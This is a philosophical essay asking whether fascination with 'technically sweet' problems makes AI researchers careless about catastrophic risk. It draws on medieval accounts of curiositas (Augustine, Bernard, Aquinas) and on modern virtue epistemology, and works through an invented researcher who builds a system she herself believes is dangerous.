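# Vicious curiosity and the pull of the "technically sweet" in AI research

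## The desire to know, and the charge against those who build AI

Curiosity is the desire to find something out. Teachers try to encourage it, and most people expect scientists to have it. *Careful Curiosity* (Stewart-Rozema, 2019) briefly traces how medieval writers treated curiosity as a vice that drew people away from religious duty and towards worldly knowledge, and how it became a virtue crucial to scientific discovery in the early modern period. The medieval vice was *curiositas*, Latin for a disordered desire to know, which is much narrower than the modern English meaning of curiosity. Most philosophers who write about curiosity today also consider it a virtue, as *Curiouser and Curiouser* (McMullin, 2025) notes when it asks why Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who wrote *Being and Time*, disagreed.

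Something like the older suspicion has come back in the argument over AI. The charge is roughly that some of the people who build frontier AI systems (the most capable general AI models at a given time) do it because the problem fascinates them, and that this fascination has spoiled their judgement of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Its vocabulary comes from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1954 that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and build it and argue about it afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, used to paraphrase that remark when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous.

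The charge would be weak if AI researchers thought the danger negligible, but many of them do not. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a group that has polled the field since 2016, asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer, published only in September 2026, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The respondents did not share a wish to slow down, since 34 percent said that faster progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years and another 34 percent said slower progress would. Only a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the frontier companies, whose staff now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked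 for names. But people inside those companies have given similar estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, as Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, though he gave this as his personal view and called the risk from present models low. The charge fits him poorly because his job is to make AI safe. It fits Jacob Coxon better, since he spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the people who make these systems, most of whom are still at work, sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in the words that International Business Times quotes in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could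 Kill Humans*.

### Being curious, and wanting a thing to work

A person may be curious at this moment about how an experiment will turn out, or may be a curious person generally. The philosopher Ross, in *The Virtue of Curiosity*, calls the passing experience a state and the standing tendency to have such experiences a trait. Shin and Kim (2019), in *Homo Curious*, liken the state to an appetite for knowledge that one specific piece of missing information can satisfy. Someone who has forgotten an actor's name wants only that name, and stops wanting it once they learn it. The trait shows over years, in how often and how readily a person feels this appetite.

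Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, found evidence that the trait of curiosity may be more than many states added up. They recruited 1,218 American adults aged 20 to 84 and gave each of them 63 trivia questions, hard enough that most people would not know the answers. To measure the state, they had participants rate from 1 to 10 how curious they were to learn each answer. To measure the trait, they used a ten-item questionnaire with statements such as "I spend hours on a problem because I can't rest without the answer." Older participants scored lower on the questionnaire than younger ones but were more curious about the trivia answers. The associations were modest in the pilot study of 193 people (a correlation with age of −0.29 for the trait and 0.16 for the state), and curiosity about trivia is much milder than obsession with a research problem.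 Still, the result bears on the charge, because if a general tendency and the response to one concrete question can go in opposite directions, then a researcher of ordinary curiosity might become obsessed with a single problem. One such episode, however intense, therefore does not establish much about the person's character.

Oppenheimer's phrase describes a solution so elegant and workable that people want to build it. That desire is slightly different from the desire to know, which ends with an answer. An astronomer who learns why a star dims has what she wanted, and the star is unchanged. Someone who wants to make something work ends up, if successful, with a working thing that other people can use, copy or steal. A person can have either desire without the other. Many engineers are content with a machine that runs for reasons they only half understand, and many theorists have no wish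 to build anything.

The desire to know and the desire to make something work sometimes overlap. Ross describes a man consumed for years by the question of whether he can build a perpetual motion machine. He looks like an inquirer because he has a question, but only a working machine could show that the answer is yes. Much of AI research has this form. A researcher who wants to know whether a larger model or a new training method will produce some ability usually has to train the model to find out. If the answer is yes, she has already built a system with that ability. "I only wanted to know" is therefore a weaker defence for her than for the astronomer. The word *fascination* is useful because it covers both desires. It means a strong absorption in a problem for its own sake, whether the aim is to understand something or to make it work.

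### Virtues and vices, of the mind and otherwise

In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a virtue is an excellence of character. Ross gives the usual account, in which a virtue is a lasting trait, so one good act is not enough, and a person acquires it partly through effort and choice over a lifetime. A vice is the corresponding defect. Aristotle placed each virtue between a vice of excess and a vice of deficiency. Ross's example is conscientiousness, which lies between fussiness and carelessness.

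A virtue requires a person to regulate a feeling so that it suits the circumstances, whereas merely having the feeling often takes no skill. Ross rejects the idea that the virtue of curiosity consists in being curious often, in the way that irritability consists in often getting irritated. Even a well-liked feeling can therefore have a vicious form, where "vicious" is only the adjective from "vice". Vicious curiosity is a settled disposition to pursue knowledge or technical success when one should not, or in ways one should not. In *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies include the pursuit of information by inappropriate means among the ways that curiosity can fail, and a person who puts strangers in danger to answer her question seems to fail in this way.

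An epistemic vice, such as dogmatism or carelessness with evidence, makes a person worse at gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. A moral vice, such as cruelty or callousness, makes a person worse at responding to what matters, above all the interests of others. Ross describes an academic whose constant curiosity about new ideas prevents her from ever finishing a rigorous piece of research. Her fault is epistemic because she ends up knowing less than she might have. Ross also mentions curiosity that encroaches on a person's valuable relationships, but he doesn't decide whether this counts against someone as a thinker or only as a friend or parent. The answer depends on whether intellectual and moral virtues are distinct. Aristotle held that they differ in kind. Linda Zagzebski, one of the philosophers who revived the study of intellectual virtue, disputes his reasons, some of which arguably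 rest on a doubtful division of the soul into a thinking part and a feeling part.

That dispute can stay open. Even if a single trait lies behind both kinds of failure, a researcher could show one without the other, so we should still ask both whether her fascination leads her to misjudge the risk and whether it leads her to give other people's safety too little weight.

### Three claims inside the charge

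People who say that curiosity has made AI researchers reckless are usually making several claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false.

Part of the charge is that fascination moves researchers to build AI. This causal claim about motive would be false of anyone who finds the problems dull but would do the same work for the salary, to beat a rival, or because they believe AI will cure diseases. Most people have mixed motives, so in practice the question is how much of the work would continue without that fascination.

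Another claim is that fascination distorts researchers' judgement, so that they underestimate the danger or never estimate it at all. The AI Impacts survey counts against the crude version, that people absorbed in building AI cannot see that it might be dangerous, since half of the respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. But their estimates could still be lower than they would be without the fascination. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", even as he called 10 percent within a decade not unreasonable. Without a correct figure to compare with, nobody can tell whether a researcher's estimate of 10 percent is too low because of wishful thinking or too high because of the mood of the moment. A low estimate does not prove bias either. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, as TVW's *The AI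 Regulation Debate* (2026) reports, and if he is right, fascination is not needed to explain his view.

It is even harder to check with a questionnaire whether researchers never make an estimate, because respondents who are asked for a probability will give one. The concerns people raise unprompted may be a better guide. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of free-text answers from AI researchers and finds that they worry mostly about nearer and more social harms. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 researchers, possibly the same one, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their chief concern. This is compatible with the 10 percent median, since a person can believe an extreme outcome has a real chance of happening and still think about other things from day to day. It is also compatible with many researchers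 having a number ready when asked but seldom thinking about the risk otherwise. The surveys do not distinguish between these two explanations.

Another claim is about character, that yielding to the fascination is a fault in the person who yields. No survey could establish this, because it depends on whether the person ought to have held back. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly lowers the risk. If that belief is true and is what keeps him there, he is not yielding to the fascination, however much he enjoys the work. But if he holds the belief only because he enjoys the work, the claim about judgement applies again, this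 time to how he judges the value of his own contribution.

An invented case shows how far the claims can diverge. Suppose a researcher called Ines thinks of a beautiful new training method that she is nearly sure will work. She is also nearly sure that nobody should try it, because she gives it a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and colleagues with nothing to gain have checked her reasoning and reached about the same figure. No rival is close behind her and nobody has offered her money, but she builds it anyway because she cannot leave it alone.

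Ines built out of fascination, so the claim about motive is true of her. The claim about judgement is false, because she sees the danger as clearly as anyone does, despite her fascination. Most people would say that she did something badly wrong, and if she does this whenever a problem is attractive enough, the fault is in her character. Her vice is moral, because she has too little regard for the people she is endangering. Outside reviewers and better forecasts might help a colleague who underrated the risk because he was absorbed in the work, but somebody would have to stop Ines, since she already agrees with the reviewers and builds anyway.

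The reverse is possible too. A researcher might build AI purely for the salary and still be so absorbed in the technical details that he never considers the danger. Fascination would then have damaged his judgement without being his motive. Or he might notice his absorption, seek out critics, listen to them honestly and still underestimate the danger. It would be harsh to call that mistake a vice.

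Real accusations divide along the same lines. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic the stakes are "well-understood" but the staff are "locked in a race to get there first". This is one former employee's impression of two large companies, but taken at face value, it faults the judgement of people at OpenAI and attributes Anthropic's conduct to rivalry rather than poor judgement. Coxon does not mention the pull of the work itself in either description.

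## Curiosity as a vice in Augustine and Aquinas

People complained about curiosity before Christian theologians made it a sin. The Greek essayist Plutarch, who lived in the first and early second centuries, considered it the disease of the busybody and defined it as a desire to learn the troubles of others. His word for it, *polypragmosyne*, is hard to translate but is closer to nosiness than to scientific interest. Plutarch's busybody wants to know who owes money and where a neighbour's wife has been. He is bored by good news and by anything people willingly show him, because he assumes that people hide only what is bad.

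Plutarch objects only to some kinds of inquiry. Later in the essay (in the text hosted by the Perseus digital library), he advises the busybody to study the sun, the phases of the moon and the different shapes of fruit instead. He calls these secrets of Nature, but writes that Nature "is not vexed" with those who find them out. He also excuses doctors who ask questions as intimate as the busybody's, because they ask in order to cure. So for Plutarch curiosity mostly goes wrong when people direct it at someone else's misfortune and mean no good by it. But he also imagines a man who tastes aconite, a deadly poison, out of curiosity about its properties, and dies before he learns what it tastes like. Plutarch uses the image only to warn people away from the secrets of the powerful, but the man doesn't fit the pattern, because he bears nobody any malice. His mistake is to answer a question by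 trial when the trial could kill him.

In Apuleius's *The Golden Ass*, a second-century Latin novel (trans. A. S. Kline, 2013), a young man called Lucius meddles with magic and turns into a donkey. He suffers bandits, wild beasts and servitude until the goddess Isis restores his human shape. Her priest then tells him that his troubles were the reward of "ill-starred curiosity", and most commentators agree. Aumiller (2022), in *The Virtue of Erotic Curiosity*, argues instead that the novel makes curiosity the single virtue through which the soul wins immortality and joy. She has a point, since a reader without much curiosity about magic and scandal would be unlikely to reach the priest's speech in the last of the eleven books.

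### The lust of the eyes

Augustine (354–430), the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, ruled out the remedy that Plutarch had offered. In *The Confessions of St. Augustin In Thirteen Books*, he lists the study of nature among the things that curiosity leads people into, along with staring at corpses and consulting magicians. The list comes in Book X, chapter 35, where he is reviewing the temptations that still trouble him and has just discussed the pleasures of the body.

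Augustine calls curiosity the "lust of the eyes", a phrase from the First Letter of John in the New Testament. He means a craving to experience and to know through any of the senses, which he thinks people disguise under the respectable name of learning. The craving is named after the eyes because people find things out mainly by looking, and so they use the word "see" for the other senses too. They say "see how it sounds" or "see how hard it is", but never "listen how it glows".

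Augustine distinguishes this craving from the desire for ordinary pleasure by what people seek out. People after pleasure seek things that are beautiful, melodious, fragrant, tasty or soft, while curious people also seek the opposite. Nobody enjoys the sight of a mangled corpse, yet people flock to one nearby and turn pale. They want to find out what it is like, not to feel the discomfort. Augustine calls this *experiendi noscendique libido*, roughly a lust for trying things out and knowing them. It is quite close to the fascination of a researcher who has to build something to learn whether it works.

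Augustine's example of the corpse also bears on the charge against AI researchers, because it suggests how someone could be drawn to a technology that they think could kill everyone. The people in the crowd knew that the corpse would horrify them, and they went to see it anyway. On Augustine's account, dread does not cancel curiosity. This is one man's observation of himself and his neighbours, and it shows only that dread and attraction can occur together, not how often they do.

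Augustine's other examples are the strange sights of the theatre, the hidden powers of nature, magic, and the habit of asking God for miracles merely to see whether He will perform them. In each case, nobody intends to do anything with the result. Of the powers of nature he writes that there is no profit in knowing them and that people "desire nothing but to know". He considers this desire a fault because he believes that human life has one purpose, the knowledge of God, and that knowledge of nature has value only so far as it leads there. According to a translator's note to the chapter, Augustine once expected the liberal sciences to lead people to divine wisdom and later regretted having said so, because many holy people lack such learning and many who have it are not holy.

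Another of Augustine's complaints depends much less on theology. He no longer goes to the circus to see a dog chase a hare, but if he rides past such a chase in the country, it can distract him from a serious thought. At home, a lizard catching flies or a spider wrapping up its prey can hold his attention. Trivial interests like these interrupt his prayers. He does go on from the spider to praise its Creator, but he admits that this was not what first drew his attention. Similarly, someone already absorbed in a problem can usually think of a good purpose for the work. The purpose may be real, but if she thought of it only afterwards, it does not explain why she started.

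Augustine counted curiosity as one of three basic vices, along with pride and pleasure. Joseph Torchia traces the development of this triad in *Restless Mind* (2013). He finds that in the *Confessions* the moral side of curiosity is closely tied to questions of knowledge, since one has to distinguish true from false knowledge before blaming anyone for pursuing the wrong kind. A reviewer for the Bryn Mawr Classical Review praises the book's clarity but finds the chapter that tries to apply Augustine to modern science the weakest, and its tone "unrelentingly apologetic".

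### Alypius opens his eyes

In Book VI, chapter 8 of the *Confessions*, Augustine describes what happened to his friend Alypius, who had gone to Rome to study law. Alypius detested the gladiatorial games, but some fellow students dragged him to the amphitheatre. He told them that they could take his body there but could not make him watch, and he kept his eyes shut. When a fighter fell and the crowd roared, Alypius, "overcome by curiosity" and sure that he would despise whatever he saw, opened his eyes. He could not look away. He grew drunk on the bloodshed, shouted with everyone else, and later went back, taking other people with him. He gave up the games only much later, and Augustine credits God with that.

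When Alypius opened his eyes, he still thought the games vile, which was partly why he felt safe in looking. Curiosity overcame his resolve while his judgement was still sound, and his judgement failed only after he had looked. His case bears on the charge against AI researchers because it suggests how a failure of character and a failure of judgement might be connected. Ines, the invented researcher who builds a system that she herself thinks nobody should build, is at the stage Alypius had reached when he opened his eyes. If she were like him, she would look at the working system a month later and no longer understand why it had worried her.

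The story of Alypius is better evidence that Augustine thought one glance could corrupt somebody than that curiosity can do so by itself. Augustine shapes the story to teach that Alypius should have relied on God instead of himself. Alypius was also under a lot of pressure from the friends who dragged him to the games and from the crowd. A pleasure in bloodshed then kept him watching, and that seems to be different from curiosity even by Augustine's own account.

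Scholars of Augustine have interpreted the Alypius episode in many ways, and Rehman (2022), in *A Thomistic Reading of Alypius' Curiositas in Augustine's Confessiones (6, 8, 13)*, argues for reading it as Thomas Aquinas would. Aquinas himself mentions Alypius in an objection to his own view. The objection is that watching games cannot be wrong, since people naturally delight in seeing things represented. Aquinas replies that watching becomes sinful when the things shown make the viewer prone to lust or cruelty. This reply puts more of the blame on what the games did to Alypius than on his wish to know why the crowd was shouting.

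### Bernard's staring monk

Bernard of Clairvaux, an abbot in twelfth-century France, wrote about curiosity as a problem of monastic discipline. His *Degrees of Humility* describes twelve steps by which a monk descends into pride, and curiosity is the first. It shows when a monk who had always seemed sensible begins to stare about him, with his head thrust forward and his ears pricked. Bernard infers that the man has stopped examining himself, because somebody who attended properly to his own condition would have no time for other people's. Pride might easily follow, since a person who no longer looks at his own faults has little to keep him humble. Bernard allows two good reasons for looking up, to ask for help and to give it.

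Bernard also imagines how Eve might have defended herself for looking at the forbidden fruit, "I stretch forth mine eyes not my hand." God had forbidden eating the fruit but had said nothing about looking at it. Bernard concedes that the look itself may not have been a guilty act, but it gave the serpent his opportunity. While she looked, he calmed her fear with lies and increased her appetite. People who work out how a dangerous thing could be made still use Eve's defence when they say, often fairly, that they have not made it. The defence is good as long as looking stays separate from taking, but Bernard worries that looking draws a person towards taking. Alypius had also trusted that he could keep the two separate when he opened his eyes.

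In *Sermons on the Song of Songs* (36:3), Bernard of Clairvaux sorts people by why they want knowledge. He calls it shameful curiosity to want to know solely in order to know, vanity to want to know in order to become known, and profiteering to want to sell one's knowledge for money or honours. He criticises neither those who want to serve others, which he calls charity, nor those who want to benefit themselves, which he calls prudence. This is a harsh judgment of anyone who studies prime numbers because they are beautiful. But because Bernard does not think a disinterested love of a problem is obviously better than a desire for money or fame, he also removes an excuse that many people find natural, that a scientist accused of recklessness was never in it for either.

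### Aquinas on wanting to know

A century later Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican friar, organized all this much more systematically. His *Summa Theologiae* consists of questions divided into articles, and each article begins with objections to the view he defends. He discusses the virtue first, in *Question 166 Studiousness*, and then the vice, in *Question 167 Curiosity*. Aquinas.cc provides both in Latin next to an English translation.

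*Studiositas*, or studiousness, is the virtue that governs the desire to know. Aquinas counts it as part of temperance, together with sobriety about food and sex, because temperance keeps people from going to excess in what they naturally want. People naturally want food and sex because they have bodies, and they naturally want knowledge because they have minds. Here Aquinas quotes the opening of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, that all people naturally desire to know. He reasons that this desire needs moderating like any other natural appetite.

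An objector points out that knowledge belongs to the intellect, whereas temperance is a moral virtue concerned with appetite. Aquinas answers that a person seeking knowledge can do two different things well. She can judge the matter correctly, which depends on the intellectual virtues, and she can want rightly, applying her mind to the right things in the right way, which depends on studiositas. Someone can therefore be excellent at the first and bad at the second, like Ines, who sees the danger clearly.

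Another objection is that temperance holds people back, while studying seems to require a push. Aquinas replies that it requires both, because the soul wants to know things, and may want it too much, while the body wants to avoid the trouble of learning. Studiositas therefore restrains the desire and also spurs on the lazy. He considers the restraint more essential to the virtue, because the desire is directly for knowledge, whereas the effort of learning is only an obstacle to be removed. So for Aquinas a lack of interest is not the opposite of vicious curiosity, and a researcher who never looked into the dangers of her work because the reading was tedious would also lack the virtue.

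The question on curiosity opens with the strongest reason for thinking that there is no such vice, which is that knowledge is good in itself and, according to Aristotle, there can be no excess of something good in itself. Aquinas accepts that knowledge of truth is good, and holds that it can be bad only accidentally, because of something that results from it, either when people grow proud of what they know or when they use it to sin. The desire for knowledge, however, can be right or wrong, just as people can want any good thing in the wrong way. Most simply, the desire goes wrong when people study in order to feel superior or to commit some wrong. It can also go wrong in itself, and Aquinas lists four ways this happens.

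### Four disorders, with and without God

One form of vicious curiosity is neglecting a study that one owes for a less useful one. Aquinas takes his example from Jerome, a Church Father of Augustine's time, who complained of priests who put aside the Gospels to read stage plays and sing pastoral love songs. The same fault can occur outside theology. An engineer whose job is to test a model for dangerous abilities, but who spends the week making it run faster because that is more fun, goes wrong in the same way. The lesser study can even be a worthy one. In an essay in Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, a new father recalls that Francis of Assisi let a fellow friar teach theology only on condition that it did not extinguish the spirit of prayer. He admits that reading a theology book is sometimes the most selfish thing he can do when a nappy needs changing. But this disorder gives no reason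 to criticise somebody who meets all her other duties before going on to a dangerous experiment.

Aquinas also says it is wrong to learn from someone by whom it is unlawful to be taught, as when people ask demons about the future. The fault lies in whom they ask, so it remains even if the demon tells the truth. The general idea does not depend on belief in demons. Results from experiments on unwilling prisoners, for example, may be accurate, but nobody should have obtained them. Aquinas gives no general account of what makes a source illicit, so anyone who wants a secular version has to supply one, presumably based on what people owe to those they learn from or about.

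The disorder that depends most on theology is seeking the truth about created things without referring it to its due end, the knowledge of God. On this view, the highest human good is perfect knowledge of the highest truth, and other truths are steps towards it. An atheist astronomer's desire for knowledge is therefore disordered, however careful and considerate she is. Paul Griffiths, who has revived the idea of this vice for modern readers, keeps the theology. Replacing God with human welfare, so that people should want knowledge only for the good it can do, would be a new claim that needs its own argument, and it would also condemn most pure mathematicians.

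Finally, people may seek truths beyond their own capacity. Aquinas quotes scripture against this ("Seek not the things that are too high for thee"), but his reason, that people who do so easily fall into error, does not depend on religious belief. It also bears on the claim that fascination distorts judgement, because a researcher absorbed in a problem may not notice that it is beyond her ability. A strict reading, though, would forbid people to learn anything difficult and would make research at the edge of human understanding sinful by definition. A more sensible version would say that the fault is to carry on as if one understood, and that this is worse when the errors will harm other people, though Aquinas does not add this last point.

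Aquinas does not mention danger to other people in describing any of the four disorders. He says that knowledge can be bad because of its results, but the results he names are pride and sin. In the article on sensory knowledge, he condemns looking that serves a harmful end, such as spying on neighbours to disparage them, but there too the person has a bad aim. Ines has no such aim; she hopes there will be no catastrophe, and builds the system anyway. Aquinas would surely have condemned her under some other heading, such as justice, but it is difficult to convict her of *curiositas* using his list. The philosopher Neil Manson, who has used some of this material for secular purposes, counts excessive risk among the reasons for not seeking knowledge.

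### The case for the defence

Neither Augustine nor Aquinas opposed learning. Aquinas calls the study of philosophy "lawful and commendable", and quotes Augustine's advice that Christians claim for their own use whatever truths pagan philosophers had found.

Augustine may never have condemned an unrestricted desire to know. Bernard Lonergan, a twentieth-century Jesuit philosopher, praised intellectual curiosity for being unrestricted, and one can argue that Augustine would have agreed. Augustine complains of people who gape, dabble in magic or let a spider interrupt their prayers, all of which fall well short of wanting to understand everything, and he never says how much knowledge is enough. On this reading, he objects to baser motives that pass for a love of knowledge, and he would have approved of Lonergan's curiosity as a form of studiositas. The reading is attractive, but it is hard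 to square with his sentence about people who investigate nature and desire nothing but to know, since their motive does not look base. It is easier to defend if the desire to understand everything leads in the end to God, as Lonergan believed, but then we can't assume Augustine would approve of a scientist whose unrestricted curiosity leaves God out.

Francis Bacon, the English statesman who drew up a programme for experimental science, addressed the verse of St Paul that Aquinas had cited, on which knowledge puffs people up. He answered in *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) that charity is the corrective. He also listed motives for learning much as Bernard had, writing that people seek it out of natural curiosity, for entertainment, for reputation or for money, and seldom to use their reason for the benefit of others. Bacon thus agreed with the moralists that idle curiosity was a poor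 motive, but he thought the study of nature was enormously useful and could relieve human suffering. His programme therefore removed one of Augustine's objections, that such knowledge brings no profit. But his defence covers only people who seek knowledge for the sake of others. A researcher who builds something because it fascinates her, and mentions the medical benefits when asked, would satisfy neither Bacon nor Bernard.

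Much of *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), by the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg, deals with what he called the "trial" of theoretical curiosity, in which Augustine is more or less the prosecutor. Blumenberg attributed the acquittal to a change in theology. Late medieval theologians insisted so strongly on God's absolute freedom that people could no longer assume that the world existed for their benefit, or that they could understand its purpose. Investigating nature was then no longer idle, because people had to do it to look after themselves, which Blumenberg called self-assertion. His history is contested, but if he was right, the modern age came to approve of curiosity because knowledge helps people in a world indifferent to them. It is not clear that this approval extends to research that might itself be the greatest danger they face.

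The historian Peter Harrison places the decisive change in seventeenth-century England. In *Curiosity, Forbidden Knowledge, and the Reformation of Natural Philosophy in Early Modern England* (2001), he argues that the promoters of the new science had either to show that their work was something other than curiosity or to raise curiosity's reputation, and that over the century curiosity went from a vice to a virtue. According to Harrison, earlier writers had asked whether the investigator was a good person and whether the object was a proper one to investigate, while their successors paid more attention to procedures and methods. The reviewers of a scientific paper today ask whether the experiment was sound and whether the data support the conclusion, but not what the scientist wanted from the answer or what she neglected in order to get it.

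## Modern accounts of when curiosity is a vice

In recent decades some philosophers have gone back to asking what sort of person makes a good inquirer. Their field, virtue epistemology, studies knowledge through the character and abilities of the people who seek it. Ross points out that few of those who call curiosity an intellectual virtue have argued for this at length, and he tries to work out what a person's curiosity must be like to count as one.

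He thinks a curious person should be discerning and mostly wonder about things worth knowing. An obsession with football transfers does her less credit than an equal obsession with a basic question of science. She should also be exacting. A student who asks why Germany suffered hyperinflation after the First World War, and is content to hear that the government had imprudent economic policies, has a true answer but almost no understanding. Curiosity should also be timely, so that it doesn't pull a person away from a better inquiry she has already begun. Finally, she should value knowledge at least partly for its own sake.

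Ross illustrates the last condition with Clement, a scientist who keeps up with controversies in his field and investigates them well, but only because he wants his colleagues' recognition and influence over his profession. When a rival explains a puzzling result, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in learning the answer. Ross accepts that Clement is curious but denies that he has the virtue of curiosity, because he does not appreciate what makes the research worth doing. Ross suggests finding out what someone really values by asking whether she inquires even when she is unlikely to be admired for it, and whether she would still care about the project if it went out of fashion.

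Many fascinated AI researchers would do fairly well by these standards. Ines, the invented researcher, wants more than a superficial answer to an important question, and she needs neither money nor applause. None of Ross's conditions concerns what happens to other people. He is describing an intellectual virtue, so this is more a limit on his subject than a mistake, but it means someone could have the virtue he describes and still put everyone in danger. Ines might even be harder to stop than Clement, who would presumably lose interest if his colleagues stopped admiring the work.

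### The virtue of leaving a question alone

In *Epistemic restraint and the vice of curiosity*, Neil Manson (2012) argues that it can often be a virtue to leave a question alone when one could answer it. He calls this virtue epistemic restraint and thinks virtue epistemologists overlook it. They define the epistemic virtues by their contribution to acquiring knowledge, so they praise restraint only when it helps a person know more or believe more carefully. James Montmarquet praises the sober inquirer, who does not let excitement lead her to believe things without evidence. Lorraine Code praises the prudent inquirer, who knows her limitations and avoids inquiries that would lead her into impossible difficulties. A researcher who refuses to believe that her new method works until she has tried it may be sober in Montmarquet's sense and still lack epistemic restraint entirely.

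Manson gives the example of Tom, who swallows a little of a substance to find out whether it is poisonous, learns that it is, and suffers terribly. Manson thinks that asking why Tom tried to find this out confuses the content of an inquiry, which is what a person seeks to find out, with its process, which is how she goes about it. Only the process was dangerous in Tom's case. He would have been just as ill if he had swallowed the substance by accident and learned nothing, and he could have learned the same fact safely from a pharmacopoeia, a reference book of drugs. Manson cites the man in Plutarch who tastes aconite as an earlier case of the same kind.

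A dangerous process can harm other people too. The scientists who discovered ionizing radiation endangered people who worked in or near their laboratories, but nobody knew the risk at the time. Scientists in Unit 731, a Japanese military unit in the Second World War, deliberately infected Chinese civilians with anthrax and plague to learn how to use the diseases as weapons. Manson distinguishes the two groups by their purposes. Today's AI researchers do not closely resemble either group. Those who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent cannot claim ignorance, but they do not mean anyone harm.

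Manson condemns risky inquiry only when the risk is needless. A film hero who breaks into an office to expose a terrorist plot may be brave where another burglar would be reckless. Manson says that telling the difference takes practical wisdom, the ability to weigh the demands of different virtues in a particular situation. This is sensible, but a theory of epistemic restraint can't settle which of AI's risks are needless. People who expect AI to cure most diseases will think fewer of them are needless than people who expect it to write advertisements.

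The purpose of an inquiry can be at fault even when its content and process are innocent. Manson imagines two chemists, Brad and Tina, who both want to find out whether a substance causes pain when swallowed, without testing it on anybody. Tina hopes to use it against bowel cancer and is worried about side effects. Brad works for the security services of a military state and wants a means of torture that leaves no evidence. Manson thinks we might well find a deep moral failing in Brad, even though his question and method are the same as Tina's.

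Manson is much more doubtful that there are facts a good person would never try to learn simply because of what they are. The exceptions he allows are private facts about individual people. Tom does wrong if he stands outside his neighbour's open window to overhear a telephone call and so learns that the neighbour has cancer. He learns the same fact innocently if he is visiting a relative in hospital, happens to see the neighbour leave the cancer ward in distress and draws the obvious conclusion. A subject can also be too trivial for the time spent on it. Manson's example is Mary, a gifted scientist who wants to understand colour perception but spends most of her waking hours reading celebrity magazines. Reading them to relax would be fine, but she reads so many that she never arrives at a theory of colour perception.

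Manson adds the social context in which someone seeks knowledge. In his example, Vicious Tony attends a girl's funeral and takes the opportunity to ask her father, an expert on eighteenth-century porcelain, what Tony's figurine is worth. Tony is wrong to ask a grieving man this at the funeral, although there is nothing wrong with wanting to know a figurine's price or with asking an expert.

Manson presents the neglect of restraint as a gap in the theory of epistemic virtue, but most of the failures he describes are moral. Tony and Brad may be excellent at acquiring knowledge, but other people suffer from their wish to have it. Mary comes closest to an epistemic fault, since her curiosity deprives her of an understanding she wanted. Manson suspects that philosophers have neglected restraint partly because they see themselves as seekers of knowledge, and partly because calling for restraint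 in science may put them on the same side as Christian fundamentalists, the Taliban and eco-anarchists.

### Owning, fleeing and caring

Other writers find the fault in a person's attitude to what she learns. In *Intellectual Appetite*, the theologian Paul Griffiths (2009) keeps the medieval contrast between *studiositas* and *curiositas* but explains it in terms of property: the studious contemplate what they know as a gift, while the curious want to own it. According to a summary by a reader named Cavadini, printed in Scriptorium Daily's *Intellectual Appetite*, both want a certain intimacy with what they come to know, and for the studious this is also a way to communion with God. A summary in Mars Hill Audio's *The vice of curiosity* adds that the curious want to create new knowledge because it will give them control over what they know. This motive is closer to the desire to make a thing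 work than anything in Aquinas's list.

Even without the theology, Griffiths's idea explains what is wrong with Clement, who cannot enjoy a discovery unless it is his. His fault is moral, something like greed or envy. The idea is less useful for judging dangerous research. A company that published full instructions for building a dangerous system would be giving its knowledge away, while a company that kept them secret for everyone's safety would look possessive. Ines might not mind if somebody else built her system first, so long as she got to see whether it worked. A reviewer in First Things' *Brain Food* admires the book's fresh insights but doubts that it fully explains intellectual appetite, and Ines's case gives that doubt some support.

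In her reading of Heidegger, McMullin finds a different fault in curiosity. The German word for curiosity, *Neugier*, means a craving for the new, and the curious person in *Being and Time* goes from one novelty to the next without staying long enough to understand any of them. On McMullin's reading, this restlessness is a way to avoid responsibility for one's own life. Nothing settles in advance who a person must be, so she has to make something of her life and answer for it, with a past she can't change and a future she doesn't control. Boredom and anxiety make her aware of this, and a steady supply of interesting things keeps both feelings away.

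The fault is partly epistemic, because someone who keeps leaving for the next novelty cannot commit to a line of inquiry long enough to reach the truth. McMullin thinks it is also moral, because such a person treats other people's lives as something to consume and judge. This description does not fit a researcher who has worked on one problem for ten years. Heidegger claims that the objects of curiosity mean nothing to the curious, but her problem means a great deal to her. Still, absorption in serious work, like gossip, might keep her from asking what she will have to answer for, and it could do so for much longer. McMullin's remedies are patience, humility and courage. Courage is needed to face truths that threaten one's idea of oneself. For someone who has devoted her career to building AI, those truths would surely include the evidence that AI is dangerous.

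McMullin also discusses an idea that Heidegger found in Greek philosophy, that the maker of a thing knows it best because he had its form in mind before he made it. Heidegger thought that modern science had kept this way of thinking but forgotten the maker, so that people believe they have merely found what they have helped to produce. His point was about how measurement determines the way things can appear to us, which is far more general than any point about machines. Still, AI researchers sometimes say they have "discovered" that a model can do something, and the word makes it easier to forget that they trained the model. Unlike the Greek craftsman, who knew what he was making, they often learn what a model can do only after they have made it.

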